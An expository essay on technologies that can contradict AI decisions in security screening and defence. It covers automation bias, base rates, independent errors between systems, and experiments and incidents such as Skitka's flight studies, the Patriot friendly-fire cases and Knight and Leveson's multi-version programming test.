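# Technologies that can contradict AI decisions: second opinions, automation bias and human override in security work

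## What it means for a technology to contradict an AI decision

Security organisations use AI to sort large numbers of cases into those that need attention and those that do not. AI systems flag bags at airports, match faces to watchlists, rank alerts on computer networks and propose military targets. In many of these uses, a person decides whether to act on the system's output, and the organisation relies on that person to catch the system's mistakes. One way to help that person is to add a second source, such as another model, sensor or person, that can disagree with the AI before anyone acts.

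In a hypothetical case, an AI at an airport checkpoint examines the X-ray image of a suitcase and clears it. The officer at the screen has watched the system clear several hundred bags since her shift began, and she notices nothing odd about this one. The checkpoint also swabs a random sample of bags for traces of explosive, and the swab from this suitcase comes back positive. Both results could be correct, since a quarry engineer's harmless luggage may carry residue. But they support opposite actions, and the officer has to either let the bag go or open it.

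The officer is the operator, the person who receives an AI system's output and can accept, question or reject it. The AI that examined the X-ray is the first system, whose output is under review. The swab test is a contradicting source, which is any second system, sensor, person or argument that can contradict the first system's output. If the officer opens the suitcase despite the clearance, she overrides the first system, which means she sets aside or reverses its output.

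An override can be a mistake. Rejecting a correct output is called under-reliance, and accepting a wrong one is called over-reliance. Both can happen with flags and with clearances. An officer over-relies when she passes a weapon that the AI cleared, or when she detains a traveller on a false face match. She under-relies when she dismisses a correct flag because the last forty were false alarms. Both terms depend on whether the output was correct, not on how carefully she checked it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking the evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. A poor image or a lack of training can also cause it.

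Operators can rely on an AI too much or too little, and it is easy to correct one fault by making the other worse. For example, an operator who rejects every output never over-relies, but also rejects the correct outputs. A contradicting source therefore has to raise more doubt about wrong outputs than about right ones, which is harder than making operators suspicious in general.

### Approving decisions and supervising a system

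"Human in the loop", the usual phrase for the operator's position, covers several different jobs. In Stuart Nelson's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), they include supervising outputs, validating predictions, making the final call and even informing the training data.

The most important distinction here is between approving each decision and supervising a running system. When an operator has to approve each decision, every bag waits until they agree, so the line stops if they aren't paying attention. A supervising operator watches the system release and divert bags by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. If that operator is inattentive, all of the system's decisions stand.

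*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, divides this range into five levels. At the first, the AI gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At the second, the AI ranks the options, and the person keeps primary authority. At the third, the system carries out constrained tasks, and the person has authority to intervene. At the fourth, the system selects and executes actions within a defined mission, and people exercise their authority earlier, through design and authorisation. At the fifth, people oversee strategy but are not involved when actions are executed. The scheme is conceptual and the essay reports no measurements, but it helps show who could receive a contradiction. At the first two levels, it reaches someone who must make a decision anyway. At the third, it has to alert a person to intervene, and at the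 top two there may be no one available to alert.

Annett and Giordano define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override outputs, either at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". The last phrase is broad enough to include a commander who approved a system's rules months earlier. A contradicting source that raised an alert during the mission would not help that commander unless the designers had also built in an automatic halt.

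Human approval is limited when operators choose among options that a machine has already selected, as they often do. Annett and Giordano report that early decision-support tools in intelligence and surveillance work narrowed the apparent choices before any human review began. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study from CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, commends AI for surfacing new insights from far more data than analysts could otherwise reach. But a system that surfaces some reports leaves out others, so an analyst can carefully approve every item on the screen without seeing what was omitted.

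### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A miss is a real threat that the screening cleared, and a false alarm is a harmless case that it flagged. How many of each an operator faces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real threats.

Suppose the checkpoint screens 100,000 items and 100 of them are threats, a base rate of 0.1%. The AI catches 90% of the threats, so it flags 90 and misses 10. It clears 95% of the 99,900 harmless items, or 94,905, and flags the other 4,995.

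| | AI flags | AI clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless items | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

The AI raises 5,085 flags, and 90 of them are real. That is 1.8%, or more than 55 false alarms for every threat caught. The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

share of flags that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

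where b is the base rate, s the share of threats that the AI catches and f the share of harmless items that it flags. Here that gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 0.018. If 10,000 of the 100,000 items were threats, the same AI would raise 13,500 flags and two-thirds of them would be real. Nothing about the machine would have changed.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide in these conditions. The AI is right on just under 95% of items, while a machine that cleared everything would be right on 99.9% and catch no threats. Similarly, an officer who dismissed every flag unread would be right about 98.2% of them but miss all 90 real threats among them.

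The ten misses are among 94,915 clearances, roughly one in 9,500, so an operator who reviews only flags never sees them. It therefore matters a great deal which outputs the contradicting source examines. A source that checks only flags can spare travellers needless searches, but it cannot recover any misses and may add some by leading the operator to dismiss a correct flag. A source that checks clearances can find the ten misses, but it may also raise new false alarms on the 94,905 harmless items.

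The example also assumes numbers that would be hard to measure at a real checkpoint. When threats are rare, few confirmed cases accumulate, and missed threats leave no record there. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellowships 2026*, a call for research proposals on subjects that British security bodies choose, lists this problem as a research topic. The topic covers whether machine learning could predict "unrepeatable, low-frequency events", and how much data, of what quality, reliable results would require for threats such as insiders and hostile reconnaissance.

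### Six kinds of contradicting source

The swab test is one of several kinds of source that can contradict an AI decision. They use different evidence, which largely determines which errors each can expose.

| Contradicting source | Evidence it works from | Errors it can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model | Usually the same image or data, with different training or design | Mistakes peculiar to the first system | Threats that the shared image does not show; mistakes that both models learned from similar data |
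| A different sensor | Another physical property of the same item, such as chemical traces | Threats that the first sensor cannot register; harmless objects that merely look dangerous on it | Threats that leave no signal on either sensor |
| A second person | The same screen, plus experience, context and perhaps a conversation with the traveller | Mistakes of context and common sense | Details too faint for a human eye; errors that the person copies after seeing the AI's answer |
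| A critic that looks for faults | The first system's output and the evidence offered for it | Unsupported steps, overlooked evidence, inconsistencies | Wrong outputs that fit all the available evidence |
| An argument for the opposite answer | The same evidence, arranged to support the other conclusion | Possibilities that the operator had not considered | Facts absent from the evidence |
| A system's own report of doubt | The first system's internal scores | Borderline cases and some unfamiliar ones | Confident mistakes |

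Only a different sensor is sure to provide new evidence. A second model, a critic and an opposing argument usually depend on the same image as the first system, so if the X-ray does not show a blade, none of them will reveal it. A second person may do better, but only if she can question the traveller or open the bag.

In security work, someone may also be trying to cause the error. LASR lists manipulation and spoofing among the conditions in which human oversight cannot always keep pace. A smuggler who has learned to fool one X-ray model may fool a similar model with the same trick, but would need a different method to get past a chemical sensor.

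The meaning of a disagreement also depends on its source. A second model could have agreed with the first, so its disagreement is informative in itself. A system built to argue for the opposite answer does so whether the original output is right or wrong, so the operator must judge whether its points are sound to learn anything from it.

An AI's report of its own doubt barely fits the definition, because there is no second source. A threat score of 0.48 on a cleared bag, just under a cut-off of 0.5, weakens the clearance without establishing that the bag is dangerous. Such a warning is easy to produce and can direct attention to borderline cases. It fails when the AI is confident but wrong, which is when an operator has least reason to look twice.

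### Explanation, veto and appeal

A contradicting source is easy to confuse with other safeguards around an AI decision. The most similar safeguard is an explanation, which describes how the first system reached its output, for example by showing which pixels formed a shape that resembled a known weapon. An operator may read the explanation, notice that the "weapon" is a shoe buckle, and reject the flag. In that case the operator contradicted the system, and the explanation only made it easier to do so.

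*TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers explainable decisions and a clear, intuitive interface under technical measures for effective oversight. Both would help an operator understand the first system, but neither guarantees the operator anything to check its decisions against. An explanation can also do harm if it is fluent and wrong. LASR warns that AI often generates the explanations too, and that these may hide flaws in the original reasoning from people who trust them without checking.

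Contradicting a decision means providing information that conflicts with it, which is different from having the power to veto it. A swab can contradict the AI's decision about a suitcase, but it takes an officer to hold the suitcase. A supervisor with a stop button can halt the line without any evidence. Some checkpoints might combine contradiction and veto with a rule that every positive swab automatically sends the bag for a search. This removes the danger that a tired officer ignores the result, but it also means that every false positive leads to a search, with no chance for anyone to use judgement.

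An appeal comes from the person affected by the decision, usually after the decision has taken effect. It can introduce facts that no system at the checkpoint had. For example, a man whom a face-matching system has confused with a suspect may be able to prove that he was in another city. But appeals correct false alarms almost exclusively, because people who are wrongly cleared, such as those carrying the ten missed threats, don't appeal.

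### What governments have asked researchers to build

People who work with these systems want ways to check them. In the UK government's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a booklet on taking new technology out of the laboratory, practitioners ask how they can know whether an AI is any good and how they can trust their systems. Several public research calls cover related topics but not contradiction itself.

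The Government Office for Science offers British intelligence fellowships worth up to £250,000 each over two years. The 2026 round lists 37 topics, and none of their titles mentions technology that contradicts an AI. Topic 17, on human intuition and gut instinct, comes closest. It covers whether AI could reduce bias when people make risky decisions in committees or after hearing others' opinions, and whether it could consider different viewpoints more objectively. In these cases the AI would be checking the people. The topic also includes the concern that an AI that fails to model experts' implicit judgement might make that judgement less reliable. In 2025, the Royal Academy of Engineering listed a more practical subject, the effectiveness of routine security scanning at border crossings.

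Other calls focus on trust, support and teamwork. Canada's Department of National Defence's *Cognition and trust* offers up to $1 million, until March 2028, for a research network on ways to assess, calibrate and maintain trust in autonomous systems in real time. A source that contradicts the system could serve that purpose, because it would give an operator a reason to trust some outputs less than others. In Innovate UK Business Connect's *Innovation Exchange challenge* (2025), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) sought ways to capture human judgement and support it with AI. NABS+ (2026), a British network for behavioural science in security and defence, lists human-AI teaming as one of three themes among the eight projects it chose in its 2025 call.

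Public research calls may not show all the work being done in this area. The University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026) offers up to three government-backed posts on how people and AI should work together in national security, but applicants propose their own projects, and some of the resulting research may be classified.

### The argument for a second source

The case for adding a contradicting source rests on four premises:

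1. An operator working alone often fails to catch the AI's errors.
2. The second source errs on different cases from the first system.
3. The operator uses the disagreement well.
4. The operator can act on it.

According to this argument, decisions improve if all four hold. Decisions are clearly better when there are fewer misses and no more false alarms, or fewer false alarms and no more misses. When one falls and the other rises, whether decisions have improved depends on how much harm each error does, and a missed bomb does far more harm than a needless search.

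Premise 1 establishes that a second source could help; if the officer already caught the AI's mistakes, it would only add expense. Without premise 2, the second source raises no objection when the first system is wrong, and its agreement may make the officer more confident in a bad clearance. Premise 3 fails if the officer ignores a sound objection or gives in to a poor one. Premise 4 fails if the suitcase is already on the aircraft when the swab result arrives, or if she lacks the authority to open it, an authority that some laws require.

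The four premises also leave a gap because they treat the operator's vigilance as fixed. An officer who knows that a swab test backs her up may look less closely at the screen, and the checkpoint could then lose some of what the test adds. A fair comparison has to measure how well the operator and the technology perform together, including what operators stop doing once they have help.

Premise 1 has some support from outside security. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, had HR and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not. This is evidence that human review does not reliably filter out bad advice, but the right answer in hiring and lending is often disputable, whereas a baggage officer who doubts the AI can open the suitcase and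 check.

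## Automation bias: why people accept wrong machine outputs

Premise 1 is that an operator working alone often fails to catch the AI's errors. Most of the evidence for it comes from research on automation bias, which psychologists began in the 1990s by studying pilots who used cockpit computers.

Some authors use "automation bias" for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) do in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The stricter sense, following an output instead of checking the evidence, is more useful for judging premise 1.

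### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes two errors that automation bias can produce. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it or despite evidence against it.

An officer makes an omission error when she clears a suitcase with a visible knife because the AI did not flag it. She makes a commission error when she detains a traveller because the AI reported a face match, even though the two faces plainly differ. At a checkpoint, omission errors add to the misses and commission errors add to the false alarms. In air defence, a commission error can mean firing on a friendly aircraft.

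The same mistake can have other causes. Suppose the AI clears the suitcase with the knife and the officer lets it pass. If the knife was plain to see but she didn't look for it because the AI had cleared the suitcase, that is automation bias. If she had stopped watching the screen because the machine had been right all morning, that is complacency, a failure to monitor that doesn't depend on any particular recommendation. Kahn and colleagues recount that the driver in the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, was watching a film when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

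She may also have looked carefully but failed to recognise the knife because she had lost skill through lack of practice over two years of AI-cleared bags. Or the image may have been ambiguous, and she may have known that the AI had a much better record than hers on such images. In that case, her trust in the AI was justified, even though it led her to miss the knife.

These causes call for different remedies. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer support in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" encourages organisations to prescribe training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. A reminder to stay alert might help the complacent officer, but it would not help the one who has forgotten what a knife looks like from the side, and it could make the officer whose trust is justified perform worse.

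### The founding experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same simulated flying task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's NASA report fully describes what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile they watched a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

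The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed on 12 of them. It failed to report six events and gave instructions that the instruments contradicted for the other six. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the six unreported events, while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. There is no comparison group for the wrong instructions because students without the aid could not receive them.

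The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was actually 94%. Those who believed it gave more bad instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. (The report's text describes the opposite relationship, but its table clearly shows this one.) Both errors were more common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

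Even so, the group with the aid did better overall. It responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the group without, because the aid's correct prompts helped on the other events. The abstract of the 1999 article states that people without automation outperformed those with it. In the NASA report's figures, that is true for the events that the aid missed but not for the task as a whole. Removing the aid would have eliminated the bias but lowered the overall score, which is why a second source is worth considering.

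### Where attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a widely cited explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks has to neglect something, and it makes sense to neglect the task that a machine seems to be handling. Complacency therefore appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as the joystick did with the gauges.

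Each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary. A reliable machine seldom errs, so she can go a long time before anything interrupts this habit. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Inattention only partly explains why people accept wrong machine outputs. Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss people who looked at the right instrument but still followed the wrong advice, either because they gave the instrument too little weight or because they didn't take in what it showed. *Accountability and automation bias*, a follow-up to the flight experiments, traced omission errors to lapses of vigilance but found a combination of causes behind commission errors. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights, some pilots later "remembered" expected cues that had not been there,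 and an operator with such a false memory would sincerely report having checked.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Attention can recover within a shift, but lost skills take longer to recover. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to weaken the human abilities it depends on.

Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. These takeovers are rare and unusually difficult because the machine handles the ordinary cases. Operators would have kept up their skills by handling those cases themselves, so automation leaves them less prepared for the difficult ones. Bainbridge adds that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they learned the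 work by hand, but their successors won't have that advantage.

She also doubted whether anyone could check a machine installed because it decides better or faster than people. An operator who cannot reproduce the machine's reasoning in the time available can judge only whether the result looks plausible, so a wrong but plausible output will get past even an alert, well-trained operator.

Accidents are consistent with this account but don't prove it. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues report concern that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also describe a flurry of alerts that made the situation very hard to understand. More direct evidence comes from a study of doctors who used AI during endoscopy (Budzyń and colleagues,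 2025). According to Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, repeatedly deferring to the AI can worsen performance without it.

Bag screening has the conditions that Bainbridge described. If an AI clears most luggage, a new officer has to judge far fewer bags herself. A second source could catch some errors that she can't, but it would not replace the practice she misses.

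### Patriot and Aegis

The best-known military cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. One began when someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died in total.

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent. Both systems track objects in the air, identify them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and guide missiles to targets. Both can leave identification to the crew, identify targets automatically, propose targets for a person to engage, or fire by themselves unless a person stops them. Since the systems can do much the same things, the comparison shows how two organisations used them.

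The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, because a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot had also earned a strong reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2003, on this account, crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including the operating philosophy, the displays and the software.

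In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved firing on a misidentified aircraft. Approving each decision in principle gives operators more control than supervising a system as it runs. In these cases their approval added no protection, because they were not in the habit of doubting the identification and had little time to do so.

The Navy tended to rely on the crew. Several sailors help identify a target on Aegis, even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military one.

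The Vincennes crew may have misread the display under stress without ever deciding to disbelieve it, which makes the case a doubtful example of the bias against automation that Kahn and colleagues see in it. The manual that documents the Navy's caution also dates from three years after the disaster. The worst failures of two systems can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody has compared them with the engagements in which operators were right to confirm or refuse. The cases do show that trained military operators can approve a lethal machine error, and that approval can become a formality when doctrine and training reward speed.

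### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the CSET study, tested a similar judgement in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their first answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected how far they followed the advice.

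This survey tested members of the public, whose mistakes had no lethal consequences, so it provides little evidence of how often an air-defence crew would err. The shape of the curve is more useful. It suggests that a short introduction to AI might move staff from mild suspicion to misplaced confidence, although the experiment compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course.

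### Experiments with current AI

A chatbot can give a wrong answer with a fluent reason for it, whereas a cockpit aid of the 1990s gave a brief instruction. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested how people respond to such answers. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of forming one's own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step while still thinking through the problem.

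In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions from a test whose questions have obvious but wrong answers. A classic question of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it answer some questions correctly and give the obvious wrong answer, with a short justification, to others.

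People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

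The 79.8% figure overstates the effect. Many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves, so some who "followed" it were agreeing with it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better. Shaw and Nave also did not observe whether people had stopped thinking, so surrender is one interpretation of the over-reliance they found.

Rewards and feedback helped in their third experiment, though less than it first appears. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, against 20.0% in the control group, and when the chatbot was wrong they answered 45.5% of questions correctly, against 30.7%. But they were also more accurate on a question they answered without the chatbot, at 64.2% against 42.4%. The rewarded group was therefore about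 19 percentage points less accurate with a wrong chatbot than without one, compared with about 12 points in the control group. This comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without help.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another experiment, in which participants could decline to answer questions. Those with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped declining. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and their confidence was roughly two and a half times as high. Paying for accuracy partly reversed this. Admitting uncertainty matters in security work because an officer who is unsure about a bag can send it for a search. If AI advice removes her doubt, she no longer has that reason to send it.

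### When people reject good advice

People also ignore correct machine outputs. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They forgave the human's errors more readily than the algorithm's. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

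The timing of errors also affects how much people trust a machine. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) kept their simulated AI free of errors for the first ten cases, because an early mistake could have turned participants against it. A real system can fail early, so two operators using the same machine could come to trust it very differently if one of them happens to see it fail in her first week.

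False alarms are the most common reason people neglect automation in practice. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which they attribute largely to false alarms. They point out that designers often set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. At the checkpoint in the earlier example, more than 98% of flags were false alarms, and an officer could learn to dismiss flags after a single shift.

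In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Without time pressure, they scored 51.5%, while regular users scored 80.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and 20.4% where it was wrong. Those who rarely or never consulted it gained little from its correct answers but were not harmed by its wrong ones.

These findings are compatible with automation bias. People tend to rely on a machine that has caused them no problems and to rely less on one that has visibly failed or keeps interrupting them. The same officer may ignore the AI's flags, which are usually wrong, and accept its clearances, which are nearly always right.

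### Training and warnings

Instructing users is the easiest remedy to apply, and Skitka tested several forms of it in a second flight experiment with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Some were told they could verify the aid's instructions, some were told they had to, and some were given an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions.

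Neither the second person nor the prompt made any difference. The explanation reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.31 for students who learned that they must verify and 3.84 for those who learned that they could. It had no effect on omission errors, as the attention account would predict, because a person can remember to doubt an instruction when it appears but has no such cue when the machine gives no instruction. Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, concluding from the wider evidence that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, even in experts.

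Holding people accountable for their performance has had mixed results. In *Accountability and automation bias*, participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

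Vicente and Matute examined warnings about AI in three experiments. Participants did an easy task, sorting fictitious tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of cells. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

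In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples that the AI got wrong. The rate was 20% for students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% for students who read neither message. The difference between the two messages was not statistically significant, but it suggests that wording matters, because they mean the same thing. Only the 20%-wrong message clearly reduced errors compared with no message, and only in the second half of the assisted task.

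The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, the warning cut errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. During assisted work, warned participants erred on 32% of the affected samples and unwarned participants on 35%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The unassisted group erred on 4%.

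The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the AI was switched off, the error rates were 15% for warned participants, 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for people who had never used it. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than the people who had never used the AI. So a warning can limit what people absorb from a faulty AI, but it doesn't reliably protect them while the AI is giving advice. More than 80% of the assisted participants said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate almost correctly, so ignorance was not the main problem. Designers can take stronger measures, such as withholding the advice until the operator has given her own answer.

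### How often an operator alone fails

Three of these experiments allow a direct comparison, because they measured people with and without a machine on cases where the machine was wrong.

| Experiment | Errors without the machine | Errors when the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, events that the aid did not report | 3% | 41% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 54% | 69% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment, no warning | 4% | 35% |
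| Vicente and Matute, third experiment, with a warning | 4% | 32% |

On the two easy tasks, people who would have been right almost every time without the machine failed on roughly a third or more of its errors. On the hard task, people failed more than half the time without the machine and even more often with it. Premise 1 therefore holds on easy cases because the machine's output led people away from answers they could have reached, and on hard cases because they had no dependable answer of their own to set against it.

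Participants caught most of the wrong recommendations about tissue samples and most of the events that Skitka's aid did not report. They did worst when the machine gave a specific wrong instruction while they were busy, or a wrong answer that already seemed natural to them. Incentives with immediate feedback helped, but a checkpoint can hardly provide that feedback, because nobody tells officers which weapons they let through.

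These percentages cannot be applied to a real checkpoint or command post. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, who had less training than a screening officer and less to lose. The machines also erred often, on about one case in eight in Skitka's experiment, one in six in Vicente and Matute's and one in two in Shaw and Nave's. In the checkpoint example, only about one clearance in 9,500 was wrong, and errors that rare are probably harder to catch. Patriot shows that professionals can fail in the same way, but their actual failure rate is unknown. Premise 1 is still reasonable to accept for busy operators who see mostly correct outputs and seldom learn of their mistakes, as in much security work.

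Skitka's results also raise a difficulty for the rest of the argument, because her students already had a source that contradicted the aid. They knew that the gauges on the same screen were always right, yet they followed 65% of the aid's instructions that the gauges contradicted. A swab result in a corner of the officer's display could go just as unnoticed.

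## Independence: when a second system's disagreement carries information

An operator can use or overlook an objection only if the second source raises one. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, that this source errs on different cases from the first system.

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a second X-ray model misses 10% of all threats. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it also misses 10% of the threats that the first system missed. If it misses 70% of those instead, the two systems have correlated errors, meaning they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

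Two accurate systems agree on most bags because both are right, so their overall rate of agreement is a poor guide to whether they are independent. A better measure is the number of cases both get wrong, counted separately for threats and harmless items.

### A second system at the checkpoint

In the checkpoint example, the first AI cleared 94,915 of 100,000 items, and ten of those were threats. Suppose the checkpoint adds a second AI that also catches 90% of threats and clears 95% of harmless items. If its errors are independent of the first AI's, it flags nine of the ten missed threats and 4,745 of the 94,905 harmless items that the first AI cleared. The officer then sees the second AI contradict 4,754 clearances, and nine of those items are threats.

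That is only one threat in 528 disagreements, but it is far more than the rate of about one in 9,500 among all the items the first system cleared. The second system flags 90% of threats and 5% of harmless items, so its flag multiplies the odds of a threat by 0.90/0.05, or 18. This figure, the likelihood ratio, measures how much information the disagreement carries.

If the second system shares 70% of the first system's misses, it flags only three of the ten threats. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.30/0.05, or 6. If its false alarms are still independent, the officer has to open almost 1,600 bags for each threat she finds.

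The checkpoint also needs a rule for acting on two results. It could search every item that either system flags, or only the items that both flag. The table compares these rules when all errors are independent and when the systems share 70% of their misses and 70% of their false alarms.

| Search an item if | Threats caught, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Threats caught, 70% shared | False alarms, 70% shared |
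|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first system flags it | 90 | 4,995 | 90 | 4,995 |
| Either system flags it | 99 | 9,740 | 93 | 6,494 |
| Both systems flag it | 81 | 250 | 87 | 3,496 |

If the two systems' errors are independent, acting on either system's flag catches nine more threats than the first system would alone and nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both flags removes about 95% of the first system's false alarms but misses nine more threats. A checkpoint looking for bombs would probably accept the extra searches, while police deciding whether to arrest someone on a face match might prefer to require both flags.

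The more the systems' errors correlate, the closer the two rules' results become. If the systems shared every error, each rule would catch 90 threats and raise 4,995 false alarms, so the second system would add only cost.

### What agreement hides

The same correlation makes agreement misleading. If the systems' errors are independent, about 90,000 items are cleared by both, and only one is a threat. If 70% of the misses are shared, the items cleared by both include seven threats. The chance that such an item is a threat is then about one in 13,000, which is little better than the one in 9,500 for the first system alone.

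The officer cannot tell which situation she is in, because she sees two clearances either way. If her organisation assumes independence, it underestimates the remaining risk by a factor of seven, and she may find it harder to doubt two machines that agree than one.

A disagreement gives someone a reason to open the bag and find out which system was right. When both systems clear a bag, nobody opens it, so shared errors never enter the records. An organisation that judges its systems by how rarely they disagree could mistake many shared errors for good performance.

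### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Safety-critical machines often carry duplicate parts, which works well when the parts wear out at different times. But a design fault is present in every copy from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of duplicate hardware does not immediately carry over to software.

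In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. The method depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, decide whether they came from a threat and signal whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program that passed 200 random tests then ran on a million more cases. Knight and Leveson compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several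 million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two cases. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

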